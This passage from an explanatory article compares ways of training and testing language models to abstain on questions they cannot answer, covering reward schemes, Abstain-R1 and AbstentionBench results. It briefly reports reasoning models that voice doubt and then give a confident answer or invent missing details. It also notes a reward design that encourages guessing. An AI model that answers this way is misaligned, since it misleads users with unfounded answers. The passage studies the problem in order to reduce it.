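(1 − c) × log P(right answer) + c × log P(no wrong answer)
```

The first term falls steeply as right answers become rare, so the model still has an incentive to attempt the questions it can solve. On AIME, a set of competition math problems, the most cautious setting for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

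A sentence in the prompt, such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing", set how cautious the model was. The models that Moon tested barely responded to a confidence threshold stated in the prompt, but this model was trained with rewards that matched each instruction. Training can apparently teach a model to follow such requests.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* rewarded abstentions as highly as right answers, so the model could never get a higher reward by answering than by abstaining. The model kept answering because training also penalized it for moving too far from its original behavior. On PopQA, Qwen3-8B mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, so its right answers fell only from about 20% of questions to 18%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, wrong answers fell from 50% to 28% and right answers from about 49% to 44%. When the researchers required an answer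 to every question, accuracy was slightly higher than before training, so the model had not lost the knowledge.

### Training on questions that have no answer

These three studies trained models to abstain when they would probably be wrong. Abstain-R1 is closer to the problem of a passage without the answer, because its training included questions with missing or contradictory information. Liang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B on 4,600 worked solutions and then used the following rewards:

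| | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unanswerable question | – | 0 | 0.3, or 1 if the model also identifies the problem |

Let *q* be the probability that the question is unanswerable, and suppose the model would get 60% of such questions right if they were answerable. Answering earns 0.6(1 − *q*) on average. Abstaining with a correct explanation earns *q* − (1 − *q*), which is higher when *q* is above about 62%. Abstaining without a correct explanation beats answering only when *q* is above about 84%. The scheme therefore rewards the model for working out what is missing before it abstains.

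It also encourages guessing on hard questions. If a question is definitely answerable, the model loses a point for saying "I don't know" but not for a wrong answer. A model trained this way may learn to recognize missing information without becoming more careful about its own mistakes.

The results on the researchers' own test, in percent, were:

| | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions right | Answerable questions refused |
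|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.4 | 48.8 | 18.8 |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 4.4 | 67.5 | 0.5 |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1 | 57.2 | 20.4 |
| Abstain-R1, no penalty for needless refusals | 82.4 | 46.1 | 36.2 |

Liang and colleagues emphasize that Abstain-R1 improved over the original model on both kinds of question. But the model in the second row is a better baseline for measuring the accuracy lost to abstention, because it also received extra training. Including unanswerable questions in the training raised refusals by 63.7 points and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 10.3. By the earlier break-even calculation, this raises overall accuracy if more than about 14% of questions are unanswerable. This threshold is far better than the hint's 45.5%, although the models and questions were different.

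The test questions came from the same sources as the first-stage training data, which probably helped. On Abstain-QA, a benchmark the model had not seen, the refusal rate on unanswerable questions rose only from 30.0% to 40.1%.

### How well do newer models abstain?

AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, is the broadest test of abstention discussed here. It has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0. Some have false premises or no known answer, and others leave out a necessary detail, as when a question about a dog's dose of medicine doesn't give the dog's weight. Another language model judged whether each reply was an abstention. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences in the scores are not very informative.

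Larger models did not abstain noticeably better. Llama 3.1 scored about the same with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion. Performance depended much more on the type of question. Models abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions about things nobody knows, but almost never on medical cases with missing patient information.

The reasoning models abstained less than their ordinary counterparts, even on mathematics and science. Letting one, s1.1, reason for longer improved its accuracy but generally did not improve abstention, and sometimes made it worse. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer, or invented the missing detail. Liang and colleagues found a similar difference on Abstain-QA, where the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 refused 9.1% of the unanswerable questions and DeepSeek-V3 refused 31.2%.

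Reasoning doesn't have to reduce abstention, though. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward improved abstention, and *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that a single example can change when a reasoning model abstains. Arora and colleagues also ran their most cautious model on a sample of AbstentionBench. Its F1 for abstaining correctly was 0.677, compared with 0.590 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the standard instruction-following model of the same size. The cautious model's reinforcement training had used only mathematics problems, so some of its caution carried over to other subjects.

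The original AbstentionBench results cover older models such as GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the 2026 studies in this section trained or examined mostly small open models. Both are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. Some recent open models already do well when they have relevant documents, as Gemma 4 31B did in the Minecraft test by Thakur and colleagues. A small model would have much less to correct in those answers than it did in ChatGPT's in 2023.

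### Where could a small supervised model still help?

A small model could help when an organization has its own rule for what counts as an answer. For example, an insurer might treat a question about a coverage limit as unanswerable if the limit appears only in a linked appendix and not in the policy itself. A large model can't work out this rule from the passage. The insurer should first try writing the rule into the prompt, but a small model trained on thousands of past decisions could be better if staff apply the rule consistently but can't fully explain it.

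A small model might also help in specialized fields. The poor results on medical cases suggest that large models may not notice which missing details matter to an expert. A small model could learn to notice them from labeled cases, if there are enough of these and they resemble the cases it will see in use.

A small model can also be useful when outside developers can't train the large model or read its internal activity. They can still run their own reading model alongside it to veto its answers or choose its prompt.

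Finally, a company may choose a large model because it is cheap or because it lets the company keep data on its own devices. Such models can be bad at abstaining even when the prompt offers the option. *Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) added "I don't know" as an option to multiple-choice questions for four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the models rarely chose it. On one test, Qwen3-4B changed 2 of its wrong answers to "I don't know" and 21 to a different option.

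Those changes are a useful warning sign. The researchers asked each question with and without the extra option and treated any change of answer as an abstention. Wrong answers fell from 40% of questions to 20%, but right answers also fell by about nine per 100 questions. The models that had been least accurate on a test benefited most, and Qwen3-4B gained nothing on a test where it was already right about 85% of the time. Since this method needs only a second request to the same model, a company should compare it with any small classifier before paying for labeled data.
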